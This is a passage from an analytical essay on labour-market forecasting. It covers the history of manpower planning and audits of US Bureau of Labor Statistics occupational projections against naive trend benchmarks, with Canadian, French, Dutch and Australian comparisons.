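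British employers have gone on reporting shortages ever since. In *Science for All?*, Smith and White (2024) trace such claims back at least seventy years and compare them with the numbers studying science and related subjects. Their data include A-level entries from 1961 to 2021. Participation in most of these subjects changed little, although government departments spent about £1 billion between 2007 and 2017 on encouraging it. In official figures for 2017, around half of recent biological science graduates were classed as overeducated for their jobs. If employers had been as short of scientists in general as they said, fewer of these graduates should have ended up in such jobs. Shortages in particular specialties are still possible, since a biologist cannot fill a vacancy for an electrical engineer.

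### Forecasts as plans and as information

In 1957 the Willink committee concluded that British medical schools were training too many doctors and recommended 10 per cent fewer students. The government acted on this advice, but a few years later hospitals depended on doctors from abroad and the government was encouraging a 10 per cent increase in student numbers. Skeffington told MPs that doctors trained overseas were carrying out more than half of all emergency operations.

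Medicine should have suited planning better than almost any other field, because training is long and the state ran the health service. Moura Castro's argument for forecasting also rests on long training, but long training makes mistakes slow to correct. A country that trains too few welders can fix the shortage within a year or two, but if it trains too few doctors it has to wait for a new intake to qualify or recruit abroad.

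Governments can also make a forecast wrong by changing their own spending. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *Science and Engineering Manpower Forecasting* that federal programmes had greatly influenced the booms and busts in the market for scientists and engineers. It wanted one office in the executive branch to set long-term goals and compare the likely results of different policies. Such forecasts would estimate the effects of the government's own choices, which is a more modest aim than predicting what the economy will need.

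European governments responded more cautiously. France left comparisons of occupational supply and demand out of its plan for 1976–80 and dropped occupational projections altogether from the next one. Hughes suggests this was because European governments intervened more in the labour market, so an official forecast of a surplus created political pressure to act, whereas North American agencies could publish detailed figures without being expected to act on them. Many European governments began to commission forecasts from independent institutes instead.

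These institutes wrote for students and careers advisers as well as ministries. Heijke's centre in Maastricht rated each occupation's prospects as poor, moderate, reasonable or good. These ratings need less precision than a plan for school places, but they are also harder to prove wrong. Neugart and Schömann defend forecasts on this basis, provided forecasters keep to broad occupational groups and users do not treat the figures as exact predictions.

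The strongest argument for manpower forecasting is that it could steady enrolments, which swing widely in many subjects and countries. One explanation for the swings is a cobweb cycle, in which students judge a career by its current pay because information about its future is hard to get. In a model by Neugart and a colleague, making that information easier to get can remove these cycles. This works only if the forecast is better than the students' own guess, and Neugart and Schömann do not expect forecasts to eliminate cycles in practice. Wilson (2001) adds that governments and individuals must make decisions about the future anyway, so forecasting is inevitable and the only real question is how to do it.

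### Rates of return to schooling

Economists who rejected the manpower requirements approach often proposed planning education as an investment. They weighed the cost of a course against the difference in earnings between people who had completed it and people who had not. Governments would expand courses with high returns and cut those with low ones.

Suppose a degree takes four years, during which a student gives up $5,000 a year in wages and the state spends another $5,000 a year on teaching. Graduates earn $3,000 a year more than other workers before tax and $2,400 more after it. The student has given up $20,000 for an extra $2,400 a year, a private return of about 12 per cent. Society has spent $40,000 for an extra $3,000, a social return of about 7.5 per cent. (This shortcut ignores the delay before the earnings start and treats them as permanent.)

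The method uses wages, which manpower planners left out, and makes costs explicit. Psacharopoulos argued that it was useful even with poor measurements, because it ruled out empty statements that a country needs 10,000 engineers by a certain year. But the earnings come from people who studied years ago, when graduates may have been much scarcer. If expansion reduces the graduates' premium from $3,000 to $2,000, the social return in the example falls from 7.5 to 5 per cent. To predict this fall, a planner must forecast the supply of graduates and how readily employers will substitute them for other workers. The economist Christopher Dougherty showed in 1971 how to include changing wages in the calculation, but doing so brings back some of the forecasting that the method was meant to avoid.

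The wage premium may also overstate what schooling adds. Employers may pay graduates more because able people tend to get degrees, in which case the same people would have earned some of the $3,000 without a degree. A graduate may also take a job that someone else would have held, so society gains less than the graduate does. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out benefits to anyone but the graduate.

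By the mid-1990s the World Bank was giving priority to primary and early secondary schooling, on the grounds that general education brought higher returns than vocational training. Vocational training's share of its education lending had fallen from 30 per cent in the 1970s to 5 per cent by 1994. Paul Bennell disputed the evidence in 1996. He found a full set of social returns for 34 developing countries, and the return to primary schooling was more than two percentage points above the return to secondary or higher education in only half of them.

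### Wages and vacancies as signals

Another proposal was to replace long-range forecasting with close monitoring of the labour market. In *Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, a World Bank paper, Adams, Middleton and Ziderman want manpower planners to become labour market analysts who supply information for private training decisions, help run training systems better, look for obstacles to competition and advise on public spending. Dougherty had proposed a similar system in 1985, in which planners would continuously follow relative wages, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment and the views of well-placed informants, and correct their decisions as they went.

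Adjusting training to current pay and vacancies works well for welders. If their pay rises and vacancies stay open, a college can add a class and see the result within a year or two, so a mistake does little harm. For nuclear engineers, these signals come a decade too early or too late. Colleges that expand whenever pay is high also risk repeating the cobweb cycle of shortage and surplus. A planner can avoid this only by asking how many people are already training and what demand will be when they finish.

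Labour-market signals are also hard to interpret without some idea of what causes them. Vacancies may rise because of a boom, low pay or a real lack of skills, and each calls for a different response. Critics complained that many labour-market information systems were lists of data to collect, with little on how output and investment affect the demand for workers. Lothar Richter, who had promoted such systems, acknowledged in 1989 that more information would mainly benefit people who build projections from alternative scenarios.

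## The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections and the size of their errors

France retreated from detailed forecasts in the 1970s, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) kept publishing projections for hundreds of occupations every other year, and it later compared most of them with what happened. These comparisons cover several decades of work by one agency using a similar method, so they are a better guide to the usual size of such errors than any single national plan.

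### From the labour force to the occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its projections in six steps. It begins with the Census Bureau's population projection, splits that population by age, sex, race and ethnic group, and multiplies each group by the share it expects to be working or looking for work. It gets these shares by extending past trends.

In the second step, BLS projects GDP by feeding its labour-force figure into a commercial model of the US economy, along with assumptions about productivity, inflation, energy prices and government policy. Because BLS wants to show lasting changes in the economy rather than the business cycle, the model always reaches full employment in the target year, meaning that the only unemployed people are those between jobs. The labour force is therefore the main limit on projected growth.

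Third, BLS divides GDP into what households, firms, governments and foreigners buy. If a shopper pays $20 for a sweater and the shop's markup is $10, BLS records $10 of demand for textiles and $10 for retailing. Fourth, it calculates how much each industry must produce, including what industries sell to one another:

> g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here *e* lists final purchases of each product, *B* gives the amount of each product that each industry uses per dollar of its output, *D* gives the share of each product that each industry makes, and *g* is the resulting output of each industry. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. For a single industry that uses 20 cents of its own product per dollar of output, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), so the industry must make $1.25 of output for every dollar it sells to final buyers.

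In the fifth step, BLS calculates each industry's jobs from its output, its wages relative to the price of its product, and a time trend that stands for technical change. The sixth step fills in the National Employment Matrix, a table of jobs by industry and occupation. BLS economists read articles, interview experts and study past data, then judge whether each occupation's share of an industry's jobs will rise or fall. They look for changes in what the industry makes, how productive its workers are, which employer or occupation does the work, and whether a machine could do it. The shares in an industry must add up to 100 per cent, so raising one means lowering others.

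The last two steps use the same ratios that Parnes used to calculate manpower requirements, so a wrong staffing pattern causes the same error in both methods. But BLS starts from the labour supply, whereas Parnes started from a growth target. BLS also allows for the effect of pay on how many people an industry employs, but pay affects the projected mix of occupations only if an analyst allows for it.

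BLS does not project shortages or surpluses, because it fits total employment to the labour force and has no figures for the supply of workers in each occupation. The projections' main readers are students and careers advisers, who see them in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. The relative growth of occupations matters more to these readers than total employment.

### Average errors of about a fifth

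Hughes collected audits from four countries in 1994. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the share of occupations forecast within 10 per cent of the actual figure, and the range of individual errors.

| Country and period | Occupations | Mean error | Within 10% | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | 29% | −43% to +136% |
| United States, 1970–80 | 64 | 22% | 38% | −47% to +89% |
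| United States, 1980–90 | 131 | 21% | 26% | −97% to +56% |
| United States, 1960–75 | 9 | 6% | 89% | −7% to +10% |
| United States, 1970–80 | 9 | 7% | 67% | −17% to +1% |
| United States, 1980–90 | 8 | 9% | 63% | −22% to +16% |
| Canada, 1961–71 | 12 | 10% | 58% | −46% to +15% |
| Canada, 1967–75 | 12 | 12% | 42% | −40% to +14% |
| Canada, 1974–81 | 10 | 13% | 70% | −43% to +10% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 79 | 12% | 35% | −47% to +25% |
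| Canada, 1986–92 | 20 | 7% | 71% | −26% to +44% |
| France, 1966–70 | 105 | 10% | not given | −63% to +21% |
| France, 1966–70 | 16 | 6% | 94% | −15% to +9% |
| France, 1971–75 | 40 | 12% | not given | not given |
| Netherlands, 1987–92 | 73 | 23% | not given | −75% to +138% |

BLS projections for broad groups met both the usual 10 per cent standard and another common test, that at least half of the projections fall within 10 per cent of the actual figures. Projections for detailed occupations met neither. In the 1970–80 evaluation, the projections for half of the 64 detailed occupations were off by more than 20 per cent.

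The French and Canadian results for detailed occupations look better partly because they cover only four and six years. The Dutch centre in Maastricht did slightly worse than BLS over a period half as long. Its equations had included economic variables, and it later relied more on recent trends.

### Better data, similar errors

Hughes saw some sign of progress in the American figures, because the average error had stayed level while BLS projected more occupations. Although Rosenthal ran the BLS projections programme himself, he concluded in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999) that accuracy had not improved. The table combines his figures with those of Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*.

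| Projection | Occupations projected | Occupations checked | Mean error | Direction of change right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 162 | 76 | 20.8% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 22.4% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 21.1% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 24.0% | 72% |
| 1988–2000 | 500 | 338 | 23.2% | about 70% |

BLS had much better data by the end of this period. It took the staffing patterns for its early projections from the census, which came every ten years. Beginning with the projections for 1978–90, it used its own survey of employers, which covered most industries every three years and listed far more occupations.

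The steady average does not seem to hide much improvement, even though the later tests included many more small occupations, which are harder to project. For occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers, the mean error was 25.6 per cent in 1980–90, 29.0 per cent in 1984–95 and 28.4 per cent in 1988–2000. For those with 500,000 or more, it was 14.5, 12.2 and 14.5 per cent.

BLS was especially slow to project decline. Of the 106 occupations in the last test that lost jobs between 1988 and 2000, it had projected losses for only 32. All 22 occupations with errors of 60 per cent or more lost jobs. The measure exaggerates such misses, because a projection that is too low can be off by at most 100 per cent of the actual figure, but the error has no limit when the projection is too high. BLS projected 45,000 typesetting machine operators for 2000 and there were only 13,000, an error of 239 per cent.

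The analysts' working rules help to explain why they missed so many declines. For 1988–2000 they described a change of 5 to 9 per cent in an occupation's share of an industry as small, 10 to 19 per cent as moderate, and 20 per cent or more as significant. Word processors and typists' share of total employment fell by 60 per cent between 1988 and 2000, while BLS had projected a fall of 19 per cent. In the early 1990s BLS widened the scale so that a "very large" change meant 50 per cent or more. Rosenthal reports that BLS projected declines for 125 occupations in 1996–2006, compared with 39 in 1984–95.

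In the main text of the Handbook, students read one of six phrases, from "much faster than average" growth to "decline", instead of these percentages. According to BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), the phrase was right for 87 of the 338 occupations and one step off for another 100. It was two or more steps off for the other 151. For 12 of these, the projected and actual outcomes were at opposite ends of the scale, as when BLS expected an occupation to grow much faster than average and it shrank.

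### Why broad groups look more accurate

Two clerical occupations from the 1988–2000 projections show how errors cancel within a group.

| Occupation | Projected for 2000 | Actual in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 924,000 | 482,000 | 92% too high |
| Shipping, receiving and traffic clerks | 591,000 | 1,025,000 | 42% too low |
| Both together | 1,515,000 | 1,507,000 | 0.5% too high |

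The projection was far too high for typists and far too low for warehouse clerks, but these errors largely cancelled out in the combined figure, which made the projection look excellent. Hughes estimated that the number of occupational groups explained about half of the differences in average error between the forecasts he compared.

Combining occupations into larger groups cannot cancel errors that all run in the same direction. BLS projected total employment of 136.2 million in 2000, but the actual figure was 143.8 million. Its projections were too low for eight of the nine major occupational groups.

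Small occupations also have larger errors because many depend on one or two industries, so a single wrong industry figure spoils the projection. Survey counts of small occupations are less reliable too. In Rosenthal's example, an occupation with 8,000 workers and a standard error of 10 per cent could easily have anywhere from 7,200 to 8,800 workers even before the projection is made.

Weighting each occupation by its size should therefore lower the average error. Alpert and Auyer give a weighted average of 4.43 per cent for 2000, against 23.2 per cent unweighted, but their other results contradict the weighted figure. Occupations with errors of 10 to 20 per cent held 26 per cent of the jobs, and those with errors above 20 per cent held another 26 per cent, so the weighted average must be at least about 8 per cent.

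### Total employment, industry mix and staffing patterns

A projection for one occupation can be wrong because BLS misjudged the number of jobs in the whole economy, their division among industries, or the staffing patterns, meaning each occupation's share of the jobs in an industry. Alpert and Auyer separated the third source of error from the first two by replacing one set of projected figures at a time with actual ones. Using the actual size of every industry with the projected staffing patterns reduced the mean error across occupations only from 23.2 to 22.6 per cent. Using the actual staffing patterns with the projected industry sizes reduced it to 9.3 per cent.

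Some occupations were exceptions. BLS projected 67 per cent too many aerospace engineers, mostly because it expected aircraft manufacturing to grow slightly, but it shrank by about 4 per cent a year. The error of 137 per cent for service station attendants came almost entirely from the staffing pattern, which changed as American drivers began to pump their own petrol.

The two kinds of error can also offset each other, as they did for the engineers in the earlier worked example. The most accurate projection in Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, was for cooks in institutions and cafeterias, which BLS got right to within 0.1 per cent. With the actual industry totals, the projection would have been off by 22 per cent, and with the actual staffing patterns, by 18 per cent.

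In the 1984–95 audit, the employment-weighted error was 7.7 per cent from staffing patterns and 5.6 per cent from industry projections. Staffing patterns were still the larger source, but by much less than in the unweighted results for 2000. The industry figure includes the error in total employment, which BLS had projected 5.6 per cent too low, so the comparison is of little use for judging the industry mix by itself.

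Analysts overestimated the effect of some technologies and underestimated that of others. They expected automation to cut the number of hand packers by 12 per cent between 1988 and 2000, but the number rose by 61 per cent. They expected bar-code readers to hold the growth of cashiers to about the average, but their number rose by 42 per cent. They underestimated the effect of computers on offices. BLS projected 385,000 more secretaries, excluding legal and medical secretaries, but their number fell by 59,000 as managers did more of their own typing and filing. Even when analysts foresaw a technology, they could misjudge whether it would raise or lower employment in an occupation, or by how much. In 1984 they expected the spread of computers to raise the number of programmers by 78 per cent by 1995. It rose by 27 per cent because better software and other computer users took over part of the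 work.

BLS projected that total employment would grow by 10.1 per cent from 2008 to 2018, but it grew by 6.7 per cent. For an occupation that had 100,000 workers in 2008 and kept pace with the economy, BLS would have projected 110,100 workers in 2018, and the actual number would have been 106,700. The error in total employment alone would have made the projection 3.2 per cent too high.

Nearly all of that error came from the first of the six steps. BLS had projected that the labour force would grow by 8.2 per cent, but it grew by 5.0 per cent, which left it 3.0 per cent smaller than projected. The population projection was within 0.3 per cent, so the mistake was in the projected share of people working or looking for work. BLS blames the unusually slow recovery from the recession of 2007–09, which was still under way when it made the projections.

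Errors in the projections of population and labour force participation can offset each other. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010) reports that the Census Bureau underestimated immigration and projected an adult population for 2006 that was 3.3 per cent too low. BLS expected women's participation to keep rising, as it had for decades, but it peaked in 1999. This error partly offset the first, so the projected labour force was only 1.7 per cent too low.

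The recession did more damage to earlier projections, as figures from BLS show.

| Projection | Projected growth | Actual growth | Direction of change right | Growth above or below average right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 15% | 1% | 84% | 57% |
| 2004–14 | 13% | 3% | 82% | 58% |
| 2006–16 | 10% | 4% | 78% | 57% |
| 2008–18 | 10% | 7% | 78% | 52% |

The errors in total growth shrank as the economy recovered, which suggests that they came largely from the assumption of full employment. BLS did not get better at predicting which occupations would outgrow the economy (last column), the part of the projections that matters most to a student. By 2018 it was right only slightly more than half the time.

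BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* compares projected and actual jobs in 16 sectors. BLS projected 152.4 million nonfarm wage and salary jobs for 2018, and there were 149.8 million. Scaling down every sector's projection by the same proportion removes that excess but still leaves about 4.0 million jobs, or 2.6 per cent, in the wrong sector. BLS had 2.0 million too few jobs in leisure and hospitality, 1.3 million too many in state and local government, and 1.1 million too many in construction.

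BLS has not published how much of the error in this period came from staffing patterns, but its other results allow a rough estimate. It added up the differences between projected and actual figures, ignoring their signs, and got 8.1 per cent for major occupational groups and 14.7 per cent for detailed occupations. These are probably differences in each occupation's share of all jobs. If so, every misplaced job counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, and about 7 per cent of jobs, half of 14.7, were projected in the wrong occupation. Errors in the sector totals can explain at most 2.6 points of that. The other 4 to 5 points must come from staffing patterns, from the mix of industries within each sector, and from changes in how statisticians defined the occupations.

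### Occupations that drop out of the tests

Auditors can check a projection only if the occupation is still defined the same way in the target year. Statisticians revised the list of American occupations between the 1960 and 1970 censuses, leaving only 76 of the 162 occupations in the 1960–75 projections comparable. For 1980–90, 132 of 687 were comparable, or 19 per cent. The share rose to 70 per cent for 1984–95 because the BLS employer survey used a stable list for most of that period. Wyatt could include only about half of the occupations projected for 2006 in the evaluation. For 2008–18, BLS excluded 81 of 840 from its evaluation.

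The lost occupations are unlikely to be a random sample. Statisticians have most reason to redraw occupational boundaries where work is changing fast, as they did in computing, and forecasters are likely to get those occupations wrong. Alpert and Auyer also left out occupations with 25,000 or fewer workers in 1988 and catch-all categories such as "all other managers". The remaining 338 occupations held about 112 million of the country's 144 million jobs. The published averages therefore probably understate the error across the full list.

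Changes in definition can also create errors for occupations that remain in an evaluation. BLS projected 615,000 electrical and electronics engineers for 2000 and counted 369,000, partly because its survey began listing computer engineers separately in 1989. The number of managers in its employer survey fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thinks the most likely cause is a narrower definition of a manager. BLS had no staffing patterns for 2000 on the old definitions, so Alpert and Auyer applied the 1998 patterns to the industries of 2000 and treated the result as the actual figures.

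The measured error of a projection can depend as much on the data used for the outcome as on the projection itself. The economist John Bishop argued in 1996 that BLS systematically underestimated the growth of skilled jobs. BLS had projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would provide 35.5 per cent of employment growth in 1984–95, and Bishop found that they had provided 58.3 per cent. But he took the outcome from a survey of households, while BLS had based its projection on data from employers, which put the figure at 38.5 per cent. Fullerton and his colleagues concluded that the two sources were not comparable. This answers the charge of a large forecasting error but does not show which survey described the labour market better.

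BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes two later ways of handling changes in occupation codes. For 2012–22, BLS kept only the occupations whose codes matched exactly in both years. For 2014–24, it converted the old codes into the new ones, merging some occupations and splitting others by their past proportions, so that every occupation stayed in the test. BLS did not evaluate the 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures.

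## Whether the Bureau's projections beat a simple trend

Whether an average error of about a fifth is good depends on how much, and how predictably, jobs move between occupations. No other organisation makes independent projections for the same occupations, so evaluators have to construct their own benchmark. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) uses two naive rules, both based only on figures available when BLS made its projections. One forecasts no change from the latest figure. The other repeats the change over the previous period of the same length, so the change from 1976 to 1988 becomes the forecast for 1988 to 2000. Wyatt notes that BLS hired Stekler and Thomas as outside researchers, and BLS now tests its projections against a naive rule itself.

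Stekler and Thomas found that the projections for 2000 were mostly about as accurate as the naive rules. BLS did much better on the size of the labour force, but partly by luck. It projected 141.1 million people, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Applying the 1988 participation rates to the Census Bureau's population projection gave only 134.8 million, but that population projection was too low. With the true population of 2000, the rates BLS projected would have given 144.7 million and the 1988 rates 138.2 million, which is closer to the actual figure.

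Between 1986 and 1994, BLS made five projections of the labour force in 2000. The 1988 projection, which the researchers tested, was the most accurate, with an error of 0.2 million. The next projection, made with two more years of data, was off by 1.5 million. The 1988 projection's greater accuracy than a naive rule is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### The 2014–24 projections against unchanged shares

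The April 2026 version of BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the 2014–24 projections with a simple forecast that every occupation would keep its 2014 share of all jobs. BLS added up the absolute differences, in percentage points, between projected and actual shares.

| | BLS | Unchanged shares |
|---|---|---|
| Summed error, 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Major groups where closer | 13 | 9 |
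| Summed error, detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations where closer | 475 | 345 |

The naive rule assumes that the mix of jobs stays the same, so its error measures how much the mix changed. The sums count each misplaced job twice, so they must be halved to give the share of jobs misplaced. By this measure, about 10.6 per cent of American jobs would have had to change occupation to turn the 2014 mix into the 2024 mix. BLS put about 9.8 per cent of jobs in the wrong occupation, so on balance its projections anticipated about 7 per cent of the change.

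Comparing shares leaves out the error in total growth. BLS projected that occupations would grow by 6.5 per cent on average, but they grew by 12.9 per cent. It expected 6 of the 22 major groups to grow by more than 8.5 per cent, and 14 did. BLS attributes the gap to the expansions that followed the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic. This error matters to a college deciding how many nurses to train, though not to a student choosing between two careers.

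Three groups account for 1.7 of the 1.9 points that BLS gained on the naive rule across the major groups: office and administrative support (an error of 1.44 points against the rule's 2.07), production (0.29 against 0.84), and healthcare practitioners and technicians (0.04 against 0.55). Offices and factories had been losing share, and healthcare gaining it, since long before 2014. The naive rule held shares constant, so it missed these shifts. A rule that extended past changes in shares would probably have captured some of them and been harder to beat, but BLS did not test one.

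BLS also splits the error by the education each occupation usually requires. About two-thirds of its gain came from occupations that need a high-school diploma or less. For those that need a doctoral or professional degree, assuming unchanged shares gave a slightly smaller summed error than BLS's projections, 0.39 against 0.42. The case for forecasting is strongest for these jobs because they take the longest to train for.

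### How often the direction is right

BLS reports that it correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 per cent of the time. But most occupations grow when the economy does. In 2014–24, 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so a forecast that all of them would grow would have been right for 82 per cent.

The BLS projections for detailed occupations from 1988 to 2000 can be compared with a simple forecast that every occupation would grow. BLS foresaw only 32 of the 106 declines that Alpert and Auyer counted, but it correctly projected growth in 202 of the 232 occupations that grew. It therefore got the direction of change right for 234 occupations, compared with 232 for the simple forecast.

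*Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026), by Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne of the Cleveland Fed, covers 647 occupations in 36 states. It tests which of three figures best matched an occupation's growth in each state from 2014 to 2024: the national BLS projection, the state's own projection, or the occupation's growth in that state from 2009 to 2014.

| | National projection | State projection | 2009–14 trend |
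|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, percentage points | 28.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| Direction right | about 60% | about 60% | about 50% |
| Correlation with actual growth | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Both official projections beat the trend, but the typical error was more than three times the average occupation's employment growth of 8.3 per cent. State agencies know their local employers, but their projections were on average no more accurate than the national figure. Their mean errors ranged from below 23 points in Connecticut and Wyoming to 40.9 in Idaho.

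The trend was a weak benchmark here because it covers only five years, starting in a deep recession, and comes from state surveys that count few workers in many occupations. If a survey overestimates the number of welders in Ohio in 2014, their growth looks too fast before 2014 and too slow afterwards. The trend will then tend to point the wrong way even if the true number of welders changed steadily. A longer national trend would be less affected by such errors.

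### Fifty years of career advice

In a 2025 paper, the economist Maxim Massenkoff compared the job prospects described in the *Occupational Outlook* from the 1940s to the 1990s with what happened to employment in each occupation. BLS first produced this career guide in 1946 for returning veterans. Its early editions described prospects mostly in words, so Massenkoff used a large language model to turn the text into data.

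Occupations with better outlooks grew much faster. According to NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), for which Massenkoff gave an interview, the top third of occupations by outlook grew by an average of 57 per cent over two decades, or about 2.3 per cent a year. The bottom third grew by 12 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Even occupations with poor outlooks usually gained jobs.

Most of this difference was already visible in past growth. *Predicting Job Loss?*, a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the outlooks were not much better than a forecast based only on growth over the previous decade. Massenkoff told NPR that the *Outlook* "wins out a little bit", and that someone who could use only one source should still choose it. He explained that jobs historically disappeared over decades, so a student could learn a good deal from which occupations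 had been growing.

The reasons BLS writers gave for their outlooks show what they could add to a trend. They expected more work for archaeologists because building the new highways would unearth artefacts, and more for vets because families moving to the suburbs would keep dogs. In the 1970s they expected less work for barbers because men were wearing their hair longer. They were less successful in 1963, when they expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of pilots. In the 1940s they wrote that the number of telegraph operators would probably decline too gradually to cause heavy layoffs.

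Using a language model to score these passages risks hindsight bias. The model's training text covers what later happened to telegraph operators and barbers, so it may rate a cautious paragraph as gloomier than a student of the time would have. That would make the *Outlook* look more accurate than it was. Since the measured gain over the trend was small, even a slight bias could account for much of it.

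### An Australian model against extrapolation

Australian forecasters beat simple trends by a wider margin, though for industries, not occupations. Since the 1990s a research centre at Monash University has forecast employment with MONASH, a model of the whole economy. The forecasters use a private firm's forecasts of economic growth and specialist agencies' forecasts for farm exports, tourism and tariffs. From these, they use the model to project output and jobs in each industry. They divide each industry's jobs among occupations by extending past trends in its mix of occupations.

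Meagher and Pang (2011), in *Labour Market Forecasting, Reliability and Workforce Development*, tested forecasts for 158 industries against trends fitted to three to nine years of survey data. The table gives average percentage errors, weighted by employment, for forecasts made from 2001–02.

| Target year | MONASH | Nine-year trend | Three-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
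| 2005–06 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 19.1 |
| 2009–10 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 29.5 |

MONASH's error was between 15 and 26 per cent smaller than that of the nine-year trend in these years. But the trends were still becoming more accurate with each added year of data at nine years, so a longer one might have narrowed the gap. Meagher and Pang, who worked at the centre that built MONASH, did not test a rule of unchanged shares, which cannot go as badly wrong as a trend fitted to a few noisy years.

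The comparison does not test staffing patterns, which caused most of the errors in the American projections. MONASH extrapolates its staffing patterns from past trends, so its economic modelling can improve an occupational forecast only through the industry totals. The average error for 340 occupations rose from 7.9 per cent after one year to 19.6 per cent after eight, but Meagher and Pang give no naive forecast for comparison.

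Some of the measured error came from the survey that supplied the actual figures. Meagher and Pang simulated two draws of the same survey and found that they differed by an average of 5.2 per cent across the 158 industries, slightly more than the model's error one year ahead. Other errors came from real changes in employment. The forecasters underestimated the rise in computer services, for example, where employment went from 121,000 to 164,000 in a single year as firms prepared for the millennium bug.

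Meagher and Pang were answering critics who thought the forecasts too unreliable for planning training places and preferred local information from employers' associations, recruitment agencies and surveys of graduates. Nobody had measured how accurate those sources were, and Meagher and Pang argue that it makes no sense to reject a forecast for its errors in favour of a method whose errors are unknown. The same reasoning applies to the American projections, despite their large errors, because a career adviser who ignores the projections has to rely on some other source.

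### Occupations that technology changed

Expert judgement should help most in forecasting the effects of new technology, because past trends don't reflect machines that nobody uses yet. BLS examined 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as vulnerable to robots and AI, and published their growth in 1999–2009 alongside their projected and actual growth in 2008–18. The table shows eight of them.

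| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Personal financial advisers | +87% | +30% | +30% |
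| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |

Telemarketers had lost more than a third of their jobs in a decade. BLS expected the decline to slow sharply, but it sped up. For the first four occupations, repeating the previous decade's percentage change would have been closer than the projection. For the last three, it would have been far too high, and BLS was right to expect the booms to fade.

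Repeating the earlier growth rate was more accurate than the BLS projection for 13 of the 26 occupations with complete figures, and less accurate for the other 13. The average error was 14.7 percentage points for BLS and 19.3 for the trend, but loan officers, financial advisers and interpreters account for half of the trend's total error. Using the trend for the 11 occupations that had shrunk and the BLS projection for the 15 that had grown would have cut the average to 10.9 points. Such a mixture is easy to find in hindsight, and the trend had a small advantage because it includes 2009, a year after the projections started. The earlier figures also leave out the self-employed. Still, the pattern suggests BLS was too ready to assume that long declines would level off.

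BLS made a similar mistake with secretaries, projecting that their number would rise by 385,000 between 1988 and 2000, when it fell by 59,000. Its analysts did expect office automation to make employment of secretaries, typists and stenographers grow more slowly than other employment. Alpert and Auyer's figures imply that secretaries' share of all jobs was projected to slip from 2.46 to 2.41 per cent, but it fell to 1.98. The share fell about ten times as much as projected, which was enough to turn the projected gain in jobs into a loss.

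New occupations can produce much larger errors in the other direction. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) compares growth of 553 per cent in the number of data scientists with a projection of 23 per cent, and argues that signs of the demand were visible early. Part of this rise may come from employers giving statisticians and analysts a new title. A trend would have helped little, because a new job title has almost no past data to extend. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) compares the projections with another possible rival, a score for how easily machines could do each occupation's work.

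### Right direction, too little change

Heppner complains that BLS often gets the direction of change right but underestimates its size, by a factor of two to three for the job mix as a whole. This gives BLS too much credit on direction, since in the figures for 1988–2000 it predicted it hardly better than someone who expected every occupation to grow.

BLS projections understated how widely growth would vary across occupations. In Alpert and Auyer's audit of 338 occupations, BLS projected growth of more than 30 per cent for 39, but 107 grew that fast. It projected growth of between zero and 30 per cent for about two-thirds of occupations, but only 37 per cent ended up in that range.

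A good forecast should vary less than the outcomes, however, because it leaves out changes that can't be predicted. Whether BLS should have projected larger changes depends on how well its projections match the outcomes. Suppose that actual growth rates vary 2.5 times as much as projected ones, which is the middle of Heppner's range. A forecaster would then minimize squared errors by multiplying each projection's distance from the average by 2.5 times the correlation between projected and actual growth. If the correlation is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.25, so the projections were somewhat too close to the average. The Cleveland Fed found a correlation of 0.23 for the national projections in individual states. That gives a multiplier of about 0.6, and projections farther from the average would have been less accurate. Errors in the state surveys lower that correlation, so the multiplier for the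 whole country is probably higher.

Large changes are also rare, so an analyst who forecasts a collapse without strong evidence will usually be wrong. BLS found that, between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of all jobs, shrank by 25 per cent or more per decade. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 per cent per decade.

Heppner recommends that BLS require a rigorous justification when analysts depart from an established trend. This would have improved the projections for telemarketers and programmers, but it would have worsened the one for interpreters if analysts had found it hard to justify expecting a boom to fade. His proposal to publish a range of uncertainty doesn't have this drawback. BLS projected 303,800 telemarketers for 2018, and there were 167,700. A range extending down to 217,000, the number implied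 by the previous decade's decline, would still have been too high, but it would have shown people considering the work that the occupation might lose a third of its jobs.

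## Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, ten years on

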